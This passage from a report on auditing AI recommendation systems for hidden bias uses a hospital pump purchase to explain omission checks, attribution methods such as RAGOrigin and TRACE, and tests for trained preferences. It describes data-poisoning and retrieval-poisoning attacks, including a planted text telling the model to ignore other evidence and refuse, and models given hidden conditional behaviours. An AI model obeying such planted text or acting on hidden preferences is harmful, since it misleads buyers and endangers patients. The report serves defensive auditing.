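The pipeline was much worse than the ordinary judge at detecting fabrications, because an invented fact doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. An operator using such a pipeline therefore needs a separate check that the sources support each statement. The single prompt did not have this weakness, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. The pipeline cost about $0.45 per note and the prompt about $0.05.

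An overall coverage score misses most omissions. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and incomplete ones 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. In the smaller test set, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the overall score caught 7.6% of incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

Both methods still miss most omissions, so passing the check is weak evidence that a summary is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 summaries omit something important. Given its detection and false-positive rates, the pipeline would flag about 74 of these and about 19 of the other 700, so roughly 80% of its flags would be correct. But 226 of the 907 summaries that passed, or 25%, would still have an omission, only slightly below the 30% before the check.

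Both methods did worst when the main statement of a fact was missing but a restatement remained elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. In the hospital's case, a summary might mention A's recall in a closing section on maintenance but not under safety. An officer who reads only the safety section would then choose the wrong supplier, even though the summary arguably isn't deficient.

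A stronger objection is that the pipeline resembles the method used to create the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a separate recipe with different prompts performed about as well. A physician who didn't know which method had given which verdict also sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the ordinary judge. This evidence helps, but the physician was one of the paper's authors, and nobody outside the team has checked whether clinicians would care about the planted omissions.

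The rates also changed on 261 notes from real products. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those notes probably had omissions that the review missed, so these figures are upper limits on the false-alarm rates. The hospital would need to set its thresholds using its own summaries.

### How the choice of importance standard can bias an audit

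Every check for omissions depends on someone's view of which facts matter. Suppose the vendor supplies the standard for the pump purchase, rating cost and delivery as decisive but treating recalls as background. The same answer then covers three of four decisive facts (75%) instead of two of four (50%), and the missing recall no longer triggers a flag. The result could favour A even if the auditor marked every fact accurately.

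A written rubric makes ratings more consistent. Fox and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.177 without a written rubric and 0.662 with one, though the two tests used different models and facts. Consistent ratings can still be wrong. The physician graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical, without seeing its grades, and gave only one the same grade. After reviewing the context, the physician accepted six of the pipeline's grades and considered all ten facts clinically material.

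An alternative is to learn which information matters from what clinicians included in past summaries. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmitEHR*, using records of 5,000 hospital admissions. GPT-5-mini labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the source notes by whether the clinician's summary of the stay reflected its content, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict these labels. To check a new summary, OmitEHR uses this model to rank the sentences in the patient's notes, then asks a language model whether the summary covers each of the top 100. It reports any that are missing as possible omissions.

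To validate OmitEHR, two clinicians reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, they assessed ten possible omissions proposed by OmitEHR and ten proposed by a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated importance, without knowing which system had proposed each one. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other pipeline, while both clinicians confirmed 2.84 and 0.68, respectively.

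These results show that OmitEHR's suggestions were better, but not what share of all omissions it found. Measuring that share would require clinicians to read each full record, which averages about 580 sentences. The limit of 100 sentences probably leaves many omissions unchecked, since the clinician's summary reflected content from about 220 sentences in an average test admission. The review also included no decoys, such as facts that the summary did cover, so Lin and colleagues couldn't measure how readily the clinicians confirmed false suggestions.

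The main problem with using a learned standard to audit for bias is that it reproduces past omissions. If the hospital's old purchasing summaries rarely mentioned alarm faults, a model trained on them would rate alarm faults as unimportant. If staff who preferred A wrote the summaries, the model could learn to rate A's strengths as important.

The auditor can reduce this risk by deriving the standard from the hospital's decision rule before anyone sees the answer and by removing suppliers' names before rating the facts. It is also worth rating the facts again under a second reasonable standard. If the answer passes under only one, the auditor should report both results and explain the difference.

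### Changing one source fact

Once the auditor has chosen a fact, another way to look for it is to change it in the source and see whether the summary becomes less likely. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) call this method *COVERAGE-TRACE*. It replaces the fact with a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds" for "nearly three quarters", and keeps the summary fixed. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are given each version of the source:

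Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). If the summary contains the fact, the change should make it less probable and Δ should be large. Suppose one summary has an ℓ of −2.10 with the original source and −2.35 with the altered one, so its Δ is 0.25. Another has −2.05 and −2.07, so its Δ is only 0.02, which suggests that it left the fact out. Averaging over several alternatives makes the result less dependent on the choice of replacement.

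The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The method's AUROC, the probability that a summary missing the fact gets a higher omission score than one containing it, was 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, compared with 0.640 for the best alternative tested. Deleting an unrelated part of the source gave results near 0.5, so the signal came from the chosen fact.

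However, some of this signal came from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the fact without changing its meaning, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, from 0.713 to 0.779 in the comparable uncorrected test, which used one alternative per fact. A summary that states A's recall in different words could therefore appear to omit it. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. An auditor who already knows which fact to look for could instead ask a strong model whether the summary states it, but the paper's comparison with this approach used only small models.

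### Errors of the automated checker

What the operator shows the checker can also bias it. Many systems give it a procedural trace, which lists the steps the first model supposedly took, such as checking each requirement and verifying the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a trace can lead the checker to reject good work, although operators might worry more that a confident trace would persuade it to accept bad work.

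The researchers asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the models could always see the review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the trace and whether each review named its restaurant. The trace ranged from none at all to a detailed account, which falsely described the broken requirement as verified when the recommendation was wrong.

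The models rejected 99–100% of wrong recommendations at every level of trace, but three of the five also rejected more correct recommendations as the traces became more elaborate. The table shows how often they rejected correct recommendations with no trace and with the most elaborate one.

| Model | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
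| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Across all five models, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with unlabelled reviews, while d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones, stayed roughly constant (2.42 and 2.68). The models had become more likely to judge a recommendation bad, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

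Some of the rejections may have been reasonable if the checker couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. About 60% of the stated reasons for wrong rejections of unlabelled evidence mentioned this problem. The increase with labelled reviews is stronger evidence that the trace distorted the judgement. Confidence ratings didn't always reveal the errors. Qwen3-Next-80B's ratings averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

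Liu and Gao found that models auditing code challenged false alarms but often accepted false assurances that a safety check was present. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that their models didn't accept false claims of verification. The results may differ because their restaurant tasks put the contrary evidence in a few short reviews, while the code auditors had to establish that something was missing from a function of up to 150 lines. If so, a false statement that "A has no unresolved recalls" would be most dangerous when the checker has to search a long file to refute it.

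Liu and Gao showed code auditors the line of code that contradicted each false assurance, but the auditors' accuracy didn't improve. Their separate check, which lists the contradicted claims, raised accuracy with false assurances from 0.59 to 0.72 on the code used to develop it, close to the 12-point gain in the final test. Removing the contradicted claims without mentioning them raised it less, by about 0.06 on the development code.

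The separate checking step can also reject genuine warnings. When deepseek-chat checked individual claims, it rejected 2% of true statements that a safeguard was present, but 45% of true statements that raised a concern. A purchasing system with the same weakness might label a genuine recall as unsupported, so the operator should keep rejected warnings visible to the officer.

These experiments suggest giving the checker the sources, with each item labelled by supplier, but not the first model's account of its own checks. The hospital should also test the checker on answers with known faults. It could take 100 complete answers and make three altered copies of each, removing A's decisive fact from one, removing B's from another and adding a false claim to the third. The checker's results on all 400 answers would give its detection rate for each fault and its false-alarm rate. If it detects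 the omission of B's recall much more often than the omission of A's, the checker itself is biased towards A.

### Searching for evidence that the system never retrieved

Even a perfect comparison with the evidence set can't reveal a document that the search step failed to return. In the pump example, suppose the system never retrieved the two facts about recalls. Missing this evidence would raise the answer's scores, because the answer would then cover five of eight facts (62.5%) instead of five of ten, and both of the remaining decisive facts (100%).

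The auditor therefore needs to search independently, writing the queries from the hospital's decision rule without looking at the system's queries or results, and using a different search tool where possible. The auditor should check the regulator's recall database directly, search for both suppliers in the same way, and look specifically for evidence against the recommended one. Recording the queries and search dates lets someone else repeat the search. Checking publication dates keeps the auditor from blaming the system for omitting a notice that was published after its answer.

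The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. If the system found n₁ relevant documents, the auditor found n₂ and m appeared in both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of catching, can also estimate how many relevant documents exist. If the system found 12, the auditor found 10 and six appeared in both searches, the estimate is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the searches found 16 different documents, so about four may remain undiscovered.

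The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every document is equally easy to find. Real searches tend to return the same popular pages, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The hospital should treat four as a minimum and shouldn't take complete overlap as proof that nothing is missing.

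## Tracing a biased answer to its cause

Even if an auditor finds that a document was planted, missing or slanted, something else may have caused the recommendation, such as the system prompt, a saved memory or the model's own preferences. To find the cause, the auditor reconstructs what the model received, changes one part at a time and checks whether the answer changes.

### The records an investigation needs

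If the hospital's system recommended supplier A in March and an auditor investigates in October, the documents, system prompt and model may all have changed. The auditor can rerun the case only if the operator saved the right records in March.

| Record | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| The officer's question and the searches the system made from it | Whether the wording steered the search |
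| Every retrieved document, including those the answer doesn't cite | Which documents could have influenced the answer |
| The text of each document as the model received it | Whether someone has since edited or deleted it |
| Each document's rank | Whether the ranking favoured A |
| The system prompt and saved memories | Whether an instruction favoured A |
| The model's version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
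| The model's own answer and the one the officer saw | Whether other software changed the answer |

The last row matters because many systems apply fixed rules to the model's answer. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested such rules on 600 questions about invented or simplified policies. The rules changed 401 of the model's decisions: 181 from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong decision to another. An auditor who had only the final decisions would blame the model for the 137 errors that the rules caused.

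The same study measured audit completeness, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct a decision that a system records without extra software. Systems without retrieval scored 0.625, ordinary retrieval systems scored about 0.81, and the study's own retrieval system scored 0.874 without its audit step and 1.000 with it. The score does not measure whether decisions are correct, and adding the audit step raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 53.8%.

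Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give document identifiers, version numbers, timestamps and hashes as examples of audit fields, but they don't list the fields they scored. A score of 0.81 could therefore mean a missing timestamp or something much more serious. Even a perfect score may not be enough for a rerun, because a hash is only a short code calculated from a text. It shows whether the text has changed but can't restore the original, so the hospital should require the full text.

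### Removing documents and running the question again

With these records, the auditor can remove one document from the saved evidence set and ask the question again, repeating both versions several times to compare rates:

influence of a document = share of runs recommending A with all documents − share without that document

If the system recommends option A in 18 of 20 runs with a forum post and 6 of 20 without it, the post's influence is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The search step should stay off during this test. Otherwise it may replace the removed post with the next document in the ranking, and the result will reflect both the removal and the replacement.

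Removing one document at a time fails to identify the cause when several documents have the same effect. Suppose someone has planted documents X and Y, and either is enough to make the system recommend A every time. With neither, it never recommends A. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so each gets a score of zero, although together they fully control the answer.

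Shapley values solve this problem. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In principle, the auditor adds the documents one by one, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the result. A document's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the result over all the orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when X arrives | Change when Y arrives |
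|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y, then X | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Adding genuine documents that have no effect would leave these values at one half each. The values always add up to the total effect of the evidence, which is 1 here.

However, Shapley values don't tell the auditor which documents to remove. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that works only when two planted texts appear together. One text makes different claims for different years, and the other tells the model which year to use. Removing either text stops the attack, so the simple method gives each an influence of 1. Their Shapley values are again one half each. The auditor should therefore also report the result for each document alone and for the pair. If either document alone is enough to bias the answer, the operator has to remove both.

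Calculating Shapley values can take many model runs. Ten documents form 1,024 possible sets, so running each set 20 times takes 20,480 answers. Sampling 100 random orders of the documents, with one run after each document is added, gives an estimate from about 1,000 answers. Grouping documents that make the same claim and removing each group together takes even fewer.

Duplication may also explain why AttriBoT, a general attribution tool, did badly on planted texts. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one text at a time. Zhang and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and AttriBoT missed 33% to 52% of them, depending on the attack. They attribute the misses to its use of a single measure of influence. But removing one text would often have little effect when four others support the same answer.

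### RAGForensics: asking a model about each document

An auditor can't test every combination when the document store holds millions of texts. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method, RAGForensics, which starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported.

1. The system's search step fetches the top five documents for the question.
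2. A language model reads each document separately and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether that answer is correct.
3. The software removes the documents that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops when the model has cleared five documents.

To use RAGForensics, an investigator needs the full document store and the ability to query the search software and a language model, but not access to the internals of either. Zhang and colleagues tested it against three attacks on three sets of factual questions, with 50 wrong answers for each pairing of attack and question set. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones.

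RAGForensics was also tested against two attacks its creators designed to evade it. In one, each planted text claimed it would lead the model to the correct answer, and in the other, each contained the correct answer. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of genuine ones.

These two tests gave too favourable a picture. *Who Taught the Lie?*, by most of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On one question set, RAGForensics missed 61% to 80% of the planted texts, and the attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time after the researchers removed the texts it had flagged. One planted text instructed the model to ignore everything else and reply that it couldn't provide false information. The judging model classified this as a standard disclaimer and did not flag the text. A rival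 could use a similar text to make the hospital's system refuse to assess supplier B.

### RAGOrigin: scoring and sorting documents

*Who Taught the Lie?* also introduces RAGOrigin, which starts from the same kind of report but relies on measurements instead of a model's assessment of each document.

1. The software ranks all documents by their similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of five. It stops once half of the groups it has tried fail to reproduce the wrong answer.
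2. It gives each document in these groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small stand-in model predicts the question after reading it, and how well that model predicts the wrong answer.
3. It converts each score to a common scale and averages the three.
4. It sorts the documents into two clusters by their averages and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

The common scale measures how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average for the documents examined. For example, a document with scores of 1.4, 1.1 and 1.7 averages 1.4, while one with 0.6, −0.3 and −0.9 averages −0.2. The first would probably fall in the planted cluster.

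To use RAGOrigin, an investigator needs the document store, the search software's similarity scores and the ability to query the system's model. The investigator also needs a stand-in model whose word probabilities are available, which can be a free one such as Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five question sets, whose document stores held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

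They then tested three changes that an attacker who knew the method might make to each planted text: adding a genuine passage, a planted passage about another question, or a string of characters chosen to lower two of the three scores. On one question set, RAGOrigin still found essentially all the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of genuine ones. This is better evidence than RAGForensics had at first, but the same team again designed both the method and the attacks.

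Like the RAGDefender filter, RAGOrigin divides the documents into two clusters, so it flags at least one document even if nobody has planted any. To address this, the researchers first ask the model the question without documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check correctly identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack.

The check wouldn't protect an honest document that contains a mistake. If supplier B's price list is out of date, the model would probably give a different answer without it, so RAGOrigin could label the list as planted. It may also miss planted text that doesn't stand out. Xu and colleagues warn that attackers increasingly use fluent text that fits in with the rest of a collection, while many defences rely on planted text looking unusual.

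### TRACE: measuring the influence of individual words

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which calculates how strongly each token in a document affects the probability of a fixed reply, "Yes, the answer is:", and looks for influential tokens that recur across documents. TRACE runs before the system answers, so no one has to report an error first.

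influence of token i = ‖∇ᵢ log P(reply | document)‖

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient, the rate of change as the numbers representing token i change, and the bars mean its overall size.

1. TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question.
2. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in at least three or four of the five documents, depending on the setting.
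3. It repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the fixed reply, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur across enough documents.

The recurring phrase is often the answer the attacker wanted. But TRACE ignores words from the question, so it could miss supplier A's name if the officer asked whether to buy from A or B.

Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use TRACE directly on most commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG with six small models and three sets of factual questions. Averaged over three of the models, a balanced setting detected 88% of poisoned evidence sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. Another setting detected over 90% of poisoned sets for nearly all models, and a third, stricter setting kept false alarms below 10%.

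If 1% of questions had poisoned evidence, only about 6% of the alarms from the balanced setting would be correct. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen and then checking whatever it flags.

Their results don't show how well TRACE works against an attacker who knows the method. They acknowledge that TRACE isn't designed to detect a single planted document and might miss planted texts that each word the target answer differently. An attacker who knows this could vary the wording to try to evade detection.

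The table compares the three methods. The error rates have different bases, because TRACE assesses a whole evidence set and the others assess individual documents.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reported wrong answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs the model's weights | No | Only those of a free stand-in model | Yes |
| Missed in the main tests | Up to 3.2% of planted texts | Up to 1% of planted texts | About 12% of poisoned evidence sets |
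| Wrongly flagged | Up to 2.7% of genuine texts | Up to 3% of genuine texts | About 13% of clean evidence sets |
| Known weakness | Attacks that cause refusals | Always flags at least one document | Genuine documents that agree |

### What traceback cannot settle

A genuine recall notice should change the recommendation, so a document's influence doesn't prove that it is malicious. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on 17 evidence sets in which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. The false-alarm rate was 39%, three times the usual rate. The sample is small, but the result suggests that TRACE, like RAGDefender, can wrongly flag agreement among genuine sources as an attack.

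An attacker could also exploit traceback by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If supplier A complained about every recommendation of supplier B, RAGForensics would search for documents that support B, and the operator might delete genuine reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin has this weakness and recommend that a person check its findings. The hospital should check who wrote a document and whether its claims are true before removing it.

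A document that the model never received has no influence to measure. The auditor has to find it through an independent search, add it to the saved evidence, and run the question again. If A's share of recommendations falls from 90% to 20%, the omission mattered. Traceback alone could miss even deliberate deletion. In one of the RAGOrigin tests, the attacker planted texts and also deleted the documents that contained the correct answer. RAGOrigin still found the planted texts, but it has no step that would reveal the deletions.

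Removing a document can change an answer even when an instruction is partly responsible for the bias. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to treat supplier A's website as authoritative. Removing A's page changes the recommendation, so an auditor who examines only documents would attribute the bias to the page. But the page might have had almost no effect without the instruction.

### Replays that separate the possible causes

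To separate these causes, the auditor changes one part of the saved case at a time, restoring the original before each new change. Each replay needs the same number of runs, perhaps 20.

| Replay | What changes | Likely cause if A's share falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original case | Nothing | None, since this sets the rate for comparison |
| 2. Source | Checked versions take the place of suspect documents | False or altered documents |
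| 3. Selector | A different search method chooses from the same document store | The search or ranking step |
| 4. Prompt | Neutral text takes the place of a suspect instruction | The system prompt |
| 5. Memory | The system runs without its saved notes | A saved note |
| 6. Model | Another model receives the same text | The original model's preferences or its way of reading evidence |

If the first replay rarely recommends A, the original answer may have been a chance result, or the records may be incomplete. The auditor should find out which before interpreting the other replays.

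In the selector replay, the new search method should follow a rule the auditor wrote in advance, such as retrieving equal numbers of recall notices and trial reports for each supplier where they exist. The auditor should use a copy of the document store from the date of the original answer, because a current copy would make it hard to separate the effects of changed documents from those of changed ranking. The auditor also has to check that the new method isn't biased itself.

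The model replay comes last because its result is the least specific. Two models can differ in training, preferences and response to instructions. If another model chooses B, that is a reason to examine the original model, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the original to favour A.

Changing one part at a time can give a misleading result when two parts work together. Suppose the auditor runs all four combinations of documents and system prompts and gets these invented results:

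| Share of runs recommending A | Original system prompt | Neutral system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 90% | 45% |
| Checked documents | 40% | 40% |

Nearly all the bias comes from combining the original documents with the original prompt. The original documents add only 5 percentage points to A's share under the neutral prompt, and the original prompt adds nothing with the checked documents. Replacing only the documents lowers the share by 50 points, and replacing only the prompt lowers it by 45, so either input alone can seem to explain almost the whole effect.

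Shapley values can divide the 50-point effect between the documents and the prompt. The documents add 5 points if they are added first and 50 if they are added second, an average of 27.5. The prompt adds 0 points if it is added first and 45 if it is added second, an average of 22.5. These figures don't measure blame, since the operator may have written the instruction for a good reason before anyone altered the documents.

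The auditor should then repeat the sequence on a sample of purchases to see whether the same cause keeps appearing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some of these records, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

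| Provision | Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
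| Article 15(5) | Protect the system against attacks, including data poisoning where appropriate | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Do not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system | 2 February 2025 |

A provider develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it professionally. The hospital would normally be the deployer and its software vendor the provider. A system that only recommends which pumps to buy probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list purchasing. The ban in Article 5 could still apply if a hidden preference for A met its conditions on distorted decisions and significant harm, for example to patients.

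The Act also leaves gaps for an investigation like this one. Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, so a planted web page doesn't clearly count, though its broader duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs probably covers it. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but not specifically the text of every retrieved document. Even where the Act applies, the six-month minimum could expire before an October investigation of a March purchase. The hospital should list the records it needs in its contract with the vendor and require the vendor to keep them for at least as long as the hospital might want to challenge a purchase.

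## Finding preferences trained into the model

If the auditor replays the hospital's purchase with checked documents, a neutral system prompt and no saved notes, and the system still usually recommends supplier A, the model may have learned a preference for A in training. Such a preference would not appear in the documents or instructions, so the auditor has to look for it in the model's answers or internal calculations.

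### How training creates a preference

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it then learns from a smaller set of examples how an assistant should answer. An outsider who publishes false pages about pumps might get them into the pretraining text, while a vendor that adapts a model for hospitals controls the fine-tuning. A preference can also arise by accident, through the repeated exposure described in *BiasBusters*, so a supplier with a lot of press coverage might benefit.

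Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by fine-tuning models on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. Both methods worked, so an auditor who can read the fine-tuning data should look for descriptions of the model favouring A as well as examples of it recommending A.

Reading the training data may not reveal a preference, so a clean-looking training set is weak evidence that the model has none. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta by training them on text that had no visible connection to either.

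### What the poisoning experiments produced

Poisoning pretraining takes surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents was enough to poison models of every size, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. Planting 100 documents did not work.

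The poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. In smaller experiments, a trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they normally refused. A preference for supplier A, which these experiments did not test, might take more planted documents, because genuine text about pumps would compete with them, whereas ordinary text does not contain an invented trigger. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language switching.

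*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) included an attack called belief manipulation, which is closer to the hospital's problem. The paper argues that this attack would probably get past most filters on training data. That is plausible, since filters for toxic or garbled text are not designed to remove a fluent page praising A's pumps. The paper also estimates that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone.

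In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested the effect of adding false medical information to a model's training data. AHRQ, a US health agency, says in its summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that the resulting models could endanger patients. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful responses by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that common medical benchmarks also failed to detect the poisoned models. A hospital therefore can't rule out poisoning by checking that a new model does well on medical exam questions.

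The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's medical claims with a database of known relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. But it checks for false claims, so it would probably miss a model that gives only true reasons for recommending A.

### Constant and conditional preferences

A constant preference affects most answers on a topic, while a conditional one appears only in certain contexts. AuditBench, the collection of test models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, includes both kinds. Some of its models flatter every user, while others give only positive feedback to people who seem to be researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treat everyone else normally. A purchasing model might favour A in every purchase, or only when the buyer is a public hospital.

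Conditional preferences are easy to miss because the test questions may never meet the condition. If the condition applies to a share q of the questions an auditor might write, then

P(no question meets the condition) = (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of questions, drawn at random. With q at 1%, a set of 50 questions has a 61% chance of missing the condition altogether. The auditor would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of including it even once.

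A preference that appears in only one context may also barely change the overall total. Suppose a model always picks A for public hospitals and picks it half the time otherwise. If public hospitals appear in 10 of 200 questions, A's expected share rises only from 50% to 52.5%. The auditor should therefore choose the contexts in advance, write enough questions for each one and report the results for each separately. For the hospital, these contexts could include the type of buyer, the size of the order, the country and the language.

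### Counting recommendations

The simplest test needs only a chat window. The auditor writes a few hundred short questions, each giving two suppliers' records and asking the model to name one supplier. The auditor enters each question in a new conversation, with search and memory turned off, and randomizes which supplier gets which record and which supplier comes first. The names must be real, because a trained preference would probably be tied to a real name and wouldn't appear with the invented suppliers that suit other tests.

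The auditor then asks a reference model the same questions, ideally the model the vendor started from. This comparison matters because many models may favour a well-known supplier, as GPT-4 Turbo's reliance on product names suggests.

Suppose the hospital's model recommends A in 124 of 200 answers and the reference model does so in 104. The two models disagree on 46 questions. On 33 of these, only the hospital's model chooses A, and on the other 13, only the reference model does. McNemar's test, used earlier to compare prompts, gives

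χ² = (33 − 13)² ÷ (33 + 13) = 400 ÷ 46 ≈ 8.7

and a p-value of about 0.003. If the auditor was interested only in A from the start, this is good evidence that the models treat A differently.

Comparing the hospital's model with a reference model doesn't show why they differ. The hospital's model might have more recent training data that covers a real recall of B's pumps. Both models could also have learned the same preference from the same web pages, and the comparison would then show no difference. Testing several reference models from different developers reduces the risk of a shared preference going unnoticed. The auditor should add cases where B clearly wins under the hospital's rule, because choosing A in those cases is an error whatever its cause.

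Counting works well when the auditor knows the topic. Talaei and colleagues used 50 questions about animals to measure the preference for owls, and one of their models mentioned owls in 94% of its answers. The hospital knows it wants to buy pumps, so it can ask about them directly. A regulator checking a general-purpose model has a much harder task, because the preference could concern anything.

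### Testing many possible favourites

An auditor who tests many suppliers, with no particular one in mind, is likely to find some that look like favourites by chance. If the model has no preference for any of 40 suppliers and the auditor tests each at the 5% significance level, an average of two will produce a significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

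The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 suppliers, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. Supplier A's p-value of 0.003 would no longer count as significant.

The Holm correction gives the same protection but can detect more real preferences. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 40, the next with 0.05 ÷ 39 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Here is how it would treat the four smallest p-values in an invented audit:

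| Supplier | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | Significant |
| K | 0.0011 | 0.00128 | Significant |
| P | 0.0015 | 0.00132 | Not significant, so the auditor stops |
| A | 0.0030 | None | Not significant |

The number of tests also depends on the number of contexts. Testing 40 suppliers in five contexts makes 200 tests, which lowers the first threshold to 0.00025. The auditor must count every comparison, even those that seemed too uninteresting to report.

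Stricter thresholds make real preferences harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.00125, the auditor needs about twice as many questions as at 0.05 to have the same chance of detecting a given preference. The auditor can instead use one set of questions to find likely favourites and a new set to test only those suppliers. If four suppliers are tested this way, the threshold for the second test is 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. The auditor can't reuse the first set, because those suppliers were picked for their results on it.

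Repeating an investigation also raises the chance of a false positive. If an automated investigator wrongly reports a preference in 5% of its sessions, 30 independent sessions have a 79% chance of producing at least one false report. Talaei and colleagues considered it unreliable to flag a model because of a single positive session, so they reported the share of 30 sessions that identified the planted preference.

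### Asking another model to spot manipulation

An auditor who doesn't know what bias to look for could ask a second model to flag manipulative answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this approach on ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial manipulation, false authority and emotional pressure. They instructed small models to produce the manipulative answers rather than training them to. Half of the test cases contained manipulation, which the researchers made obvious.

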